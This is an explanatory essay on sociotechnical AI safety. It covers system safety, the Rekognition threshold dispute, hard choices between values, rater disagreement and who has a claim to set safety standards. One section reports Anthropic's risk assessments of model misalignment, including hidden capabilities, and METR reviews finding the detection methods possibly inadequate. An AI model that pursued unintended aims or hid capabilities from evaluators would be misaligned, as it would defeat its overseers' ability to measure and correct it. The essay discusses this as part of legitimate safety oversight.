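# Sharing decisions about AI safety with the people affected

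## What it means to call AI safety sociotechnical

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of the field's research is about the model, the trained program at the core of such a system. Researchers try to make the model refuse dangerous requests, pursue the goals its makers intended and score well on tests. A sociotechnical approach treats safety as a property of the whole *sociotechnical system*, which is the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in practice. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the parts as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. In a benefits office that uses AI to look for fraud, these would be the software, the clerk who acts on its output, and the law on what a family can do when the clerk is wrong.

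Some people who take this approach also propose that those who live with an AI system's effects should share in decisions about it. A *stakeholder* is anyone involved in an AI system or affected by it, directly or indirectly. *Affected people* are the stakeholders who bear its consequences, whether or not they use it or had a say in it. *Participation* is any involvement of stakeholders in decisions about a system, from answering a survey to holding a veto. *Consultation* is participation in which people give their views and someone else decides. A patient whose scan goes through an AI program is affected without being a user. If the hospital sends her a questionnaire about the program, it has consulted her.

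### Why a reliable part can sit in an unsafe system

The engineering behind the approach is older than modern AI. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software and safety for some forty years, defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders identify as unacceptable. A part is reliable, by contrast, if it keeps doing what its designers specified, and engineers can check reliability part by part. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that engineers can determine it only by examining all the parts working together in their surroundings.

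Her simplest example, in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, is a gun. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, is both reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall, the same gun fired the same way is just as reliable but no longer safe. In one real case, a guidance system that worked safely on the Ariane 4 rocket contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory. In another, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran into a mound at the end of the runway because its software would not let the crew reverse the engines' thrust. The designers had sensibly blocked reverse thrust while the plane was in the air, but in that storm the software did not receive the signals indicating that the plane had landed, even though no component had failed.

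A system can also be safe even when its AI component makes mistakes. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. These are sometimes wrong without making flying unsafe, because fresh measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

System safety, the discipline that grew from this thinking, began with American ballistic missiles in the 1950s. The Air Force had tended to blame aircraft accidents on pilots, but missiles had no pilots. Four of a fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Investigators traced a large share of the early aerospace accidents to design, operations and management.

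The same reasoning applies to AI, as a hypothetical hospital shows. A model monitors patients' vital signs and alerts a nurse when someone seems likely to deteriorate soon. In a typical month, 50 patients deteriorate. The model flags 40 of them, misses 10 and raises 160 false alarms. With full staffing, the nurses answer all 200 alerts in time and spot 6 of the 10 missed patients on their rounds, so 4 people get treatment late. If the hospital halves the staff, the nurses can answer only 100 alerts in time. They can't tell true alerts from false ones without walking to the bed, so half of the true alerts, 20 in all, have to wait. The nurses also spot only 3 of the missed patients on their rounds. The number of people treated late rises from 4 to 27, although the model's error rate hasn't changed.

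| Situation | Alerts in the month | Alerts answered in time | Patients treated late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| Half staff, same model | 200 | 100 | 27 |
| Half staff, model misses nobody | 210 | 100 | about 26 |
| Half staff, false alarms cut to 60 | 100 | 100 | 7 |

The last two rows show that better engineering can still save lives here, but the engineer has to know about the rota to pick the right improvement. Cutting false alarms would help a great deal, while a model that missed nobody would hardly help, because the extra true alerts would join the same queue. An inquiry that stopped at the first unanswered alert would conclude only that a nurse was slow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in medicine, where an organisation makes a nurse the "human in the loop" and blames her when she fails to catch the machine's mistake.

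If safety depends on staffing, and staffing on budgets, the analyst has to decide where the analysis stops. Leveson treats a system's boundary as a choice the analyst makes for a purpose. Dobbe advises drawing it around the accident conditions that designers have some control over, then assigning the rest to institutions that can control them. The company that sells the warning model cannot hire nurses, but it can state the staffing level below which nobody should rely on the model, and the hospital or its regulator can enforce that limit.

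### Where the idea came from

The term "sociotechnical" comes from a study of a coal mine by the Tavistock Institute, which British sociologists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, describes the study, drawing on a history by the institute's Eric Trist. A mine owner hired the researchers to improve efficiency after he brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontented miners slowed down instead. Under the old method, small, stable teams had worked their own tunnels for pay by weight, so each team saw at once how it was doing and competed with the others. The machines needed many operators working together and merged everyone's output into one figure. The researchers concluded that the machinery and the miners' social order formed a single "socio-technical system",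 and that the owner would have to treat them as one to restore efficiency.

Scandinavian trade unions also took up the idea. In the late 1970s, *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) recounts, researchers began working with unions whose members feared that computers would replace them or strip the skill from their jobs. This work led to participatory design, in which workers help to shape the tools they will use. Its founders argued that workers resist a technology less when they have influence over how it is introduced. They also held that workers had a democratic right to that influence, whether or not it reduced resistance.

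Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued more generally in 1980 that artefacts have politics. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues summarise the thinking that runs through his work: particular social, political and economic forces produce each technology, so none is a neutral tool, and each serves some values over others. In the invented hospital, whoever sets the alert threshold is trading patients' risk against nurses' time, even if the setting looks like a technical detail.

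### How it reached AI safety

By 2023 governments and companies were spending substantial sums on AI safety, and people disagreed about what kind of work to fund. That July, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in the journal *Science*. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers". According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the committee that advised the US government on AI reached a similar but milder conclusion,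 that a narrow view of AI safety gives an incomplete view of safe systems.

In November 2023, a workshop at Stanford brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports an argument made there by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT. He started from a standard worry in technical safety, that a machine will optimise a stand-in for what someone wants and the stand-in will leave out some of the things she values. Under certain assumptions, enough optimisation makes her arbitrarily badly off, because the machine keeps reducing what the stand-in omits to increase what it includes. If the omitted items are people's interests, the people whom the objective ignores end up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Members of the audience replied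 that the result assumes the items are independent of one another, which real interests often are not. The result is also about whose interests the objective counts, and an engineer could add the missing interests without asking anyone.

In another talk at the workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented a method of hazard analysis that begins by naming the losses to avoid and then traces how failures of control could cause them. The discussion revealed a gap in system safety, because the method assumes some control over the system and prior knowledge of which losses matter. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chatbot that people can use for almost anything.

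Dobbe's 2025 brief applied the argument to the largest official document in the field, the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published days earlier. He examined its glossary, which defines a "system" as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters, and "safety" as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Both definitions cover only the software and leave out the user and the workplace. Dobbe acknowledges that the report's chapter on managing risk recommends system safety methods, but complains that its summary omits them. His conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron is harder to accept. If safety depends on context, anyone who calls a general-purpose model safe has to name the setting in which it is safe, but such a setting may still exist. Dobbe himself softens the point to "in some ways, yes", and advises using simpler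 models where lives are at stake.

Chen and Metcalf wrote their 2024 brief for Data & Society, a US research institute, partly because the word "sociotechnical" was losing its meaning. Policymakers left it undefined, and some technologists, they suggest, used it to dismiss social problems as someone else's job. They describe the sociotechnical approach as "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context" and deny that the term is another word for "ethical" or "good".

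### Two claims that often travel together

That denial is useful because writers in this field often move from the claim that an AI system's safety depends on its social context to the claim that affected people should hold power over the system, without acknowledging that these are different claims. After many pages on hazards and components, Dobbe writes in his brief that system safety should "give voice and power" to those who otherwise bear the brunt of hazardous technology. Kroll and colleagues make the same move when they say that meaningful involvement requires a redistribution of power and that consultation alone is not enough.

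Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. The US Navy did something close to this with SUBSAFE, which it set up after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Before then, it had lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. SUBSAFE concentrates on one hazard, flooding from which a boat cannot recover, and relies on certification, audits, training and a strong safety culture, which are as much social measures as technical ones. Leveson counts no losses since then among submarines in the programme, while Kroll and colleagues count one, the *Scorpion*, which the Navy had hurried back to sea after cutting safety work from its overhaul. The record is good on either count, and Leveson describes nothing in the programme that gives crews a vote on the standard. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) tells fellow AI researchers that no technical field,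 including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how others apply the work. A researcher could agree and still want experts to decide.

The two claims also need different support. Accident investigations provide direct, strong evidence for the first. The second is about authority, and it needs a further premise, such as that affected people know about hazards experts overlook, or that nobody may impose serious risks on others without giving them a say. The second claim could be true even if safety were a property of the model alone. Leveson's definition of safety connects the two. If safety is freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and, when stakeholders disagree, which losses count as unacceptable. The affected people could decide this, but so could courts, elected governments or professional engineers.

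### Who sets the standards now

A *safety standard* is the test a system must pass to be called safe, including which harms count and how much of each is tolerable. For the most capable models, developers write much of this standard themselves, in published frameworks that list the dangers they will test for and the safeguards that will follow. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that these frameworks, and the laws that build on them, amount to security, because they enforce boundaries that developers have drawn around the model but give no evidence that the risk across the deployed system is acceptable. The paper accepts that such boundaries can reduce harm, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards national security and crime. In the European Union, the AI Act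 sets legal requirements and leaves much of the detail to technical standards bodies and, for general-purpose models, to a code of practice. Early in 2025 Dobbe cited research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that the technology industry dominated those bodies and that attempts to widen participation had not stopped companies from writing rules for their own products. Civil society groups had given their views while the Act was being negotiated, but the EU's governments and institutions made the decisions.

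## Why people disagree about what counts as safe

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face-matching service that Amazon offered to the public and marketed to police, by searching 25,000 publicly available arrest photos for the faces of all 535 members of Congress. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to other people's arrest photos. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That works out at roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others, though 28 matches are too few to measure the gap precisely.

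Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and discards matches below a threshold the customer sets. The ACLU left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. An Amazon spokesperson replied that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs or chairs, but that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, put the figure at 99% in a post abridged in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). He also told police to treat a match as only one input among several. Amazon had repeated the test against a collection of faces 30 times larger and found no misidentifications, which Wood took to show how much the choice of threshold matters.

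Amazon had earlier been less strict. In a 2017 blog post, Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, explained how to search arrest photos with the threshold set at 85%, according to a timeline in ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

Amazon's rerun, like the original test, counted only false matches and not the people the service missed. A threshold so high that the service never returned a match would have scored perfectly but been useless to a detective. POGO's *About-Face*, an analysis by a group that monitors the US government, explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people who really are in the database. Early in 2019 the news site Gizmodo reported that Washington County's system showed officers the five closest faces, however low their scores. An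 Amazon spokesman praised the arrangement, saying the police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". The company later went back to recommending a 99% threshold.

The ACLU did not think a better threshold would make the product safe. In the ACLU's first answer to Amazon, Snow said that changing the threshold "doesn't change the danger" and could make things worse. He worried that police could follow protesters and immigration officers could monitor immigrants. Accurate matching makes both easier, so the ACLU was counting some correct matches as harms, in addition to the errors that Amazon counted.

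### Protection, robustness and resiliency

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) used the dispute as their main example in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, which examines why people arguing about AI safety so often fail to address each other's points. They start from three common meanings of safety, which are protection from harm, robustness in adverse conditions and resiliency under stress, and find a separate disagreement about each.

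Amazon and the ACLU differed on whom Rekognition should protect. Amazon judged it by whether it worked as the company had agreed with its customers, who had the documentation and could set the threshold. The ACLU judged it by whether it protected the public, including people who had never agreed to anything. The paper calls these standards private contracts and public assurances. A system can meet the first standard without meeting the second, so either one must take priority or an outside standard must cover both.

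People disagree about whether robustness means engineers should keep refining the tool until a city can use it with confidence, or the city should reform its institutions until they can handle the tool. The answer also determines whether engineers or public officials are responsible when something goes wrong. Better engineering may not satisfy everyone. The self-driving car company Waymo regularly published safety reports, but residents of Phoenix still complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a test.

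Resiliency is the ability to recover, which assumes an idea of what working properly means. Luke Stark, a scholar who compared facial recognition to plutonium, argued that ranking people's features at scale will push any government or company towards discrimination, so the law should permit almost no uses of the technology. If he is right, a face-recognition system has no properly working state to return to. The psychologist Michal Kosinski, by contrast, defended his attempt to detect sexual orientation from photographs as a way to understand people better. The paper concedes that Amazon and the ACLU never argued at this level.

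The analysis is useful, but it understates how much of the dispute was about facts. The parties disagreed about how police actually used Rekognition, and a reporter found out. They also agreed on more than their tone suggested, since neither thought 80% was suitable for police work. No test of the software addresses the two remaining disagreements: whether a company is responsible for harm caused by its default setting, and whether accurate face matching by police is a benefit or a harm.

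### Three readings of a vague word

A vague word has no clear boundary. For example, if someone removes sand from a heap one grain at a time, eventually it is plainly no longer a heap, though no single grain seems to have made the difference. In a second paper titled *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) treat "safe" as vague and set out three philosophical accounts of why the boundary of a vague word is hard to find. They connect each account to a group of AI researchers and to a kind of feedback that the group prefers.

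Epistemicists hold that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins and that people simply don't know it. On this view, there is a correct standard of safety, and when two people disagree about it, at least one is ignorant or they are talking about different things. The form of feedback that fits this view is preference learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes machines that begin uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. According to the paper, this is difficult because there may be little behaviour to observe, or because observing it may require surveillance, which is what people dispute in the case of Rekognition.

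According to semantic indeterminism, a heap is whatever a community of speakers agrees to call a heap, so Persians and Romans could draw the line in different places without either being wrong. The paper links this view to research on fairness in machine learning, which has produced many mathematical definitions of bias, and to feedback about equitable outcomes. An engineer who took this approach to Rekognition would compare false-match rates across racial groups and try to eliminate any differences. But police officers and civil rights lawyers may use the word "safe" differently, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either usage. The paper objects that this approach postpones the problem and leaves designers or stakeholders to deal with it.

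Ontic incomparabilists think that knowing everything about the sand would not reveal where the heap begins. Their counterparts in ethics hold that liberty, security and equality have no common scale, so no formula can rank every mixture of them. The feedback that goes with this view is refusal, which means rejecting a system as unsuitable instead of proposing a better setting for it. The ACLU's call for a moratorium on police use of face recognition was close to refusal. In June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence, Amazon paused its sales of the technology to police for a year, and in May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely (ACLU, 2021). Dobbe and his co-authors leave open whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society.

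These pairings are loose. An epistemicist could refuse a system until she knew more about it, and a believer in incomparable values could still want equal error rates. Even the authors seem to have had trouble with the classification. In 2020 they illustrated semantic indeterminism with Mark Zuckerberg's guess that a mathematical law governs whom people care about. In 2021 they used the same remark to illustrate epistemicism, which it fits much better. The scheme is useful for describing habits in different research communities, but a theory of vagueness is unlikely to imply a safety method.

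### Options on a par

Dobbe and colleagues prefer a different account, which they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She argues that two options can be comparable without one being better or the two being equally good, which most people assume are the only possibilities. She calls this relation parity, and a choice between such options a hard choice.

Her evidence comes from what philosophers call the small-improvement test. Suppose a town is deciding how its police should use a face-matching service to search for 100 wanted people, and a councillor is comparing how the service's settings would affect public safety. The figures are invented.

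| Option | Wanted people found | Innocent people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 90 | 40 |
| Strict threshold | 60 | 5 |
| Loose threshold, slightly improved | 90 | 39 |
| More accurate model | 90 | 5 |

After thinking it over, the councillor judges that neither the loose threshold nor the strict one is better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. If an engineer then improved the loose threshold slightly, so that police stopped 39 innocent people instead of 40, it would clearly be better than before. Yet the councillor would probably still not think it better than the strict threshold, in which case the original two were not equal.

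The test doesn't show that the options are on a par, because they might be impossible to compare. Chang has another argument against that possibility. Suppose a terrible version of the loose threshold finds only 5 wanted people and still leads police to stop 40 innocent ones. It is obviously worse than the strict threshold, so the two are comparable. This version could then be improved by one found person at a time until it finds 90. It would be odd if finding one more person could make comparable options incomparable. If no step does so, the loose and strict thresholds are comparable. Sceptics can point out that this reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap, where a series of harmless steps leads to a false conclusion. Philosophers still argue about whether the resemblance defeats the argument.

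The two papers on AI use Chang's idea more loosely than she does. Their example of comparing unlike things is someone who wants to lose weight choosing between a banana and a doughnut for breakfast. That goal makes the banana better, so the example compares options across different values but is not a case of parity. In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues defined parity as holding between values that nobody can directly measure as better, worse or equal. For Chang, parity is a positive relation between the options that would remain even if people could measure perfectly.

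### The argument from parity

The papers don't lay out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Anyone who puts an AI system to use needs a safety standard for it.
2. Setting that standard means choosing between options that serve different values.
3. Some of those options are on a par.
4. More data cannot settle a choice between options that are on a par.
5. So someone has to commit to a value.

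The papers overstate the need for an agreed standard. According to the 2021 version, every AI system requires "a consensus definition" of what being safe would mean for it. Rekognition went on sale without one, as most products do. But it could not have gone on sale without a threshold, so someone had to choose a number. If the customer never changed the setting, Amazon's choice determined how many false matches came back. A standard can therefore be in force without anyone having agreed to it or noticed it. The argument needs only this weaker claim, which is hard to deny.

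Setting a standard does not always require choosing between values. The more accurate model in the table finds as many people as the loose threshold and leads to no more wrongful stops than the strict one. A councillor who cares only about those two columns would not have to trade one against the other. A lot of safety engineering is like this, and a critic could fairly say that the papers neglect it. Most of the harms are not in dispute either. Nobody at Amazon defended false arrests, and people did not have to share a theory of value to regret the loss of Ariane 5.

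People who agree about the harms can still disagree about how to weigh them. Two people may both hate wrongful stops but disagree about how many the town should risk to find a missing child. People may also disagree about which harms to count. A resident who fears the police will track protesters could rank the more accurate model last, because it would also identify protesters more accurately. Whether an improvement leaves everyone better off therefore depends on which effects people have agreed to count.

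The claim that some options are on a par is the most disputed step. The strict threshold may be better, and the councillor may have failed to see this because she hasn't thought hard enough or doesn't know what it is like for an innocent person to be stopped at gunpoint. The small-improvement test cannot rule this out, because one fewer wrongful stop would not change an ignorant judge's mind either. The philosopher John Broome proposes instead that "better" is vague, so that in cases like this it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

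This dispute matters less to a safety engineer than one might expect. If Broome is right, or if the options are incomparable, there is no hidden fact for her to find. There is a correct answer only if the explanation from ignorance is right, and even then the missing knowledge may be moral, in which case running Rekognition on another million faces won't supply it. The argument would be easier to defend if its third step were only that the available evidence is often not enough to rank the options, with no explanation of why.

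Ignorance of ordinary facts is different, because data can fix it. Dobbe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that purely quantitative thresholds cannot determine hard choices. That is true if the options really are on a par and every relevant fact is known, but it is easy to call a choice hard before the facts are in. Suppose an audit found that the police would have located all 30 of the extra people within a day by other means. The loose threshold would lose its only advantage, and the strict one would be better. So it makes sense to look for such facts before debating values. A survey would also help by showing which threshold residents prefer, but letting the majority's preference settle the matter would be a further decision.

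So someone must commit to a value. When options are on a par rather than equal, Chang says, "it may matter very much which you choose", so people could object to deciding by coin toss. In the invented town, the loose threshold leads to 35 more wrongful stops, while the strict one leaves 30 more wanted people at large. Chang argues that a person can create a new reason by putting her will behind some feature of an option. The councillor might decide to stand for the freedom of innocent people to walk about undisturbed, and choose the strict threshold for that reason. This wouldn't mean that the strict threshold had been better all along. Leaving the software on its default setting doesn't avoid the commitment, because it leaves the decision to whoever chose the default.

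### From one person to many

Chang's theory is about a single agent weighing her own options. The 2021 paper acknowledges this and reinterprets the theory for many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, but it doesn't argue enough for the reinterpretation. It describes hard choices as political and recommends that developers resolve them through feedback and dissent at each stage of a system's development.

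One resident of the invented town lost a daughter to a man the police had failed to find, and thinks the loose threshold is clearly better. Another has been stopped by mistake four times and thinks the strict one is clearly better. The town has a serious conflict, although neither resident faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. Everyone in town might instead face a hard choice, seeing the options as on a par, and then half might commit to one and half to the other.

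Commitment is also harder to apply to a group. If the councillor commits to the strict threshold, she may have given herself a reason to choose it, but she hasn't obviously given one to the father of the murdered girl. If Amazon's engineers commit to a value, the people police stop may reasonably ask what that has to do with them, which is a question about who is entitled to make the choice.

The objection weakens the use of Chang's theory more than it weakens the conclusion. Someone who rejects the theory can still hold that a table of error rates does not determine a threshold, because ordinary disagreement among many people leaves the choice open, as parity does for one person. The two residents could accept every figure in the table, and the town still could not work out from those figures which of them to side with.

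### What raters disagree about

Researchers can measure whether people disagree about safety in practice. Developers often pay a few people to label each of a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe and then keep only the majority's label, which hides any disagreement. In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues released a dataset called DICES to show these disagreements. In one part, more than 100 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, and in another, raters from the United States and India judged 990. The researchers recorded the raters' backgrounds and kept every rating. With that many ratings of each conversation, an analyst can tell a few careless ratings from real disagreement.

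The chatbots of 2023 are out of date, but raters still disagree about newer kinds of output. In 2025 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues published a similar dataset, DIVE, for models that turn text into pictures. It covers 1,000 prompts, and its raters span many combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers found that groups differed significantly in what they perceived as harmful, and that these differences depended on the content of the picture.

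Results like these rule out the idea that every competent person sees the same line between safe and unsafe. They are weaker evidence that no correct line exists. Some disagreements come from differences in knowledge. A rater who knows that a phrase is a slur will mark it as harmful where others see nothing wrong, and the others may change their ratings once someone explains it. But two raters who understand a cruel joke equally well can still disagree about whether a chatbot should be allowed to tell it, and explaining the joke will not resolve their disagreement. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which kind of disagreement caused a given split.

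### When experts agree that the risk is low

Disagreement ought to be harder to find about catastrophes than about offensive pictures, since everyone involved wants to avoid catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company supports its misalignment assessment with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

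METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, published a response in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

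Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report about the danger of models automating research, but judged that the report did not adequately support it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold for automated AI research in its safety policy since its previous risk report, so it was both revising the threshold and reporting whether its models had crossed it.

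Much of the disagreement about what counts as safe is about facts. A method that would miss a dangerous model is a poor one whatever people's values are, and better research could fix it. The evidence may also be hard to interpret. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. More openness and more experiments might bring their views closer.

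People who agree on the best estimate of a risk still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose two reviewers both give 1 in 10,000 as their best guess of the chance that a model causes a catastrophe this year. One has strong evidence that the true figure is below 1 in 1,000, while the other can't rule out 1 in 50. Both can honestly call the risk low, but releasing the model on the second reviewer's evidence is a much bigger gamble. Someone who expects great benefits from the model, or fears that a less careful rival will release a similar one first, may accept that gamble, while someone who would suffer in the catastrophe but get little of the benefit may not. Further research could narrow the range of possible risks, but it could not settle how much uncertainty either person should accept.

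## Who has a claim to decide what is safe

When the facts about an AI system are known and people still disagree about how safe it has to be, someone must choose. The disagreement alone doesn't give that choice to the people the system affects, although some writers conclude that it does. For example, if a table of error rates leaves the choice of threshold open, neither the statistician who compiled it nor anyone else has yet been shown to have a special right to choose.

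Developers, independent technical experts, elected governments and affected people all have serious claims to decide what is safe. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss the closely related question of who should determine the values an AI system follows. They contrast "epistocratic" approaches, which defer to experts, with democratic ones, which let the people affected decide. By experts they mean experts in ethics, whereas most of the experts who now assess AI risks are engineers and scientists.

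### Four claimants

A developer has usually studied its model more closely than anyone else. It can change a setting or withdraw a product within hours, while a law can take years. If courts make it pay for the damage it causes, it also has a reason to be careful. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University cites scholars who think that leaving risk management to these companies is the only realistic strategy, because public bodies have far less expertise and money. The essay itself argues that companies' knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. It draws on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who judged, in work on firms that help set labour and environmental standards, that firms lack independence, are relatively weak on moral questions and represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger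 adds that the routines that make a company efficient can filter out the information about risk that regulators want it to find. Even a sincere company can have these weaknesses. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only about harms that a court can trace to it and that it can afford to pay for.

Independent experts can know much of what AI developers know without sharing their interest in a sale. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but still found the evidence inadequate, a distinction many voters would struggle to draw. But being good at estimating a risk doesn't make someone good at judging how much of it other people should bear. A surgeon needs her patient's consent even though she knows far better than he does how often the operation fails.

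Elected governments get their authority from voters, who can take it away. Governments can compel a company to act, and they have to weigh AI safety against everything else the public wants. But elections reveal little about what voters want on specific safety questions, because a voter who picks a party for its policies on tax and schools cannot use the same vote to express a view on alert thresholds in hospitals. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, another essay from the Knight institute, raises the possibility that AI systems shape what people want, in which case regulators may struggle to identify any public preference that the technology has not already influenced.

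The all-affected principle is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, both research scientists at Google DeepMind, say that everyone whom AI technologies will affect should have a say in the principles that govern them. They admit that nobody has settled how to gather views from around the world, or how to do it again each time people change their minds. The all-affected principle doesn't include a reason why affected people should have a say, but philosophers have offered at least three, which concern what these people know, what is fair to them and who holds power over them.

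### What affected people know

The first argument treats democracy as a way of finding things out. Applied to safety standards, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever sets a standard needs to know what the system does to people in practice.
2. Affected people have some of this knowledge, and others lack it.
3. The knowledge will not reliably influence the standard unless affected people have some power over it.
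4. So affected people should have some power over the standard.

In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared three models of how democracies acquire knowledge. The oldest is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such theorems form the technical core of arguments that democracies make good decisions because many people together judge better than one.

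Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. In a group of 11, the majority is right if at least 6 voters are. The chance of that is the sum, for every *k* from 6 to 11, of

C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*)

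where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 11. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the sum comes to about 75%. Larger groups do better still, but only if the average voter does better than a coin.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row shows why the theorem needs care, because a big electorate is almost certain to get the wrong answer on a question that misleads most people. Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. If all 11 voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, the majority is right exactly as often as the newspaper. Steingrüber and Baum note that mathematicians have proved versions with weaker assumptions, though anyone who relies on one still has to show that its assumptions hold for the decision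 in question.

They also point out that believers in rule by experts can use the theorem too, by letting only experts vote. Eleven specialists who are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority about 99% of the time, slightly better than the 101 ordinary voters in the table. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether nurses will answer an alert in time is such a question, but whether four late treatments a month are too many may not be. If two safety standards are on a par, a majority's choice between them can't be right or wrong.

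Anderson's second model, which the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, concerns diverse groups solving problems. Each member improves a solution until she gets stuck, then another takes over. The best individual solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, so under certain conditions a randomly chosen group from a large pool outperforms a group of the best solvers. An engineer looking at the invented hospital might reduce the false alarms, while a nurse might notice that two wards could share a night rota, and neither would have found the other's improvement. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, and people who disagree about a safety standard often disagree about that too.

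The third model comes from John Dewey, an American philosopher of the early twentieth century, who treated a policy as an experiment. People notice a problem, discuss it and try something. Those who live with the results report what happened, and the community revises the policy. Anderson prefers this model because it accounts for three features of democracy together: differences in what participants know, how discussion and voting affect each other, and feedback through periodic elections and protests. Condorcet's model treats voters as interchangeable, and discussion threatens the independence of their votes. In Hong and Page's model, problem solvers differ in useful ways, but they stop once they have an answer. Dewey's model treats a vote as provisional, so people who think the decision was wrong still have a role in correcting it.

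This fits many AI systems well. When a benefits office starts using software to detect fraud, managers may see payments fall and think it is working. The families whose payments it stopped by mistake are the first to know otherwise. The third step of the argument still needs support, because an office could learn about its mistakes from a complaints line without giving the families any power. Anderson's emphasis on elections suggests that power matters because officials listen more carefully to people who can remove them. Bamberger's point about company routines suggests the same, since a complaints line doesn't help if the organisation filters out the complaints.

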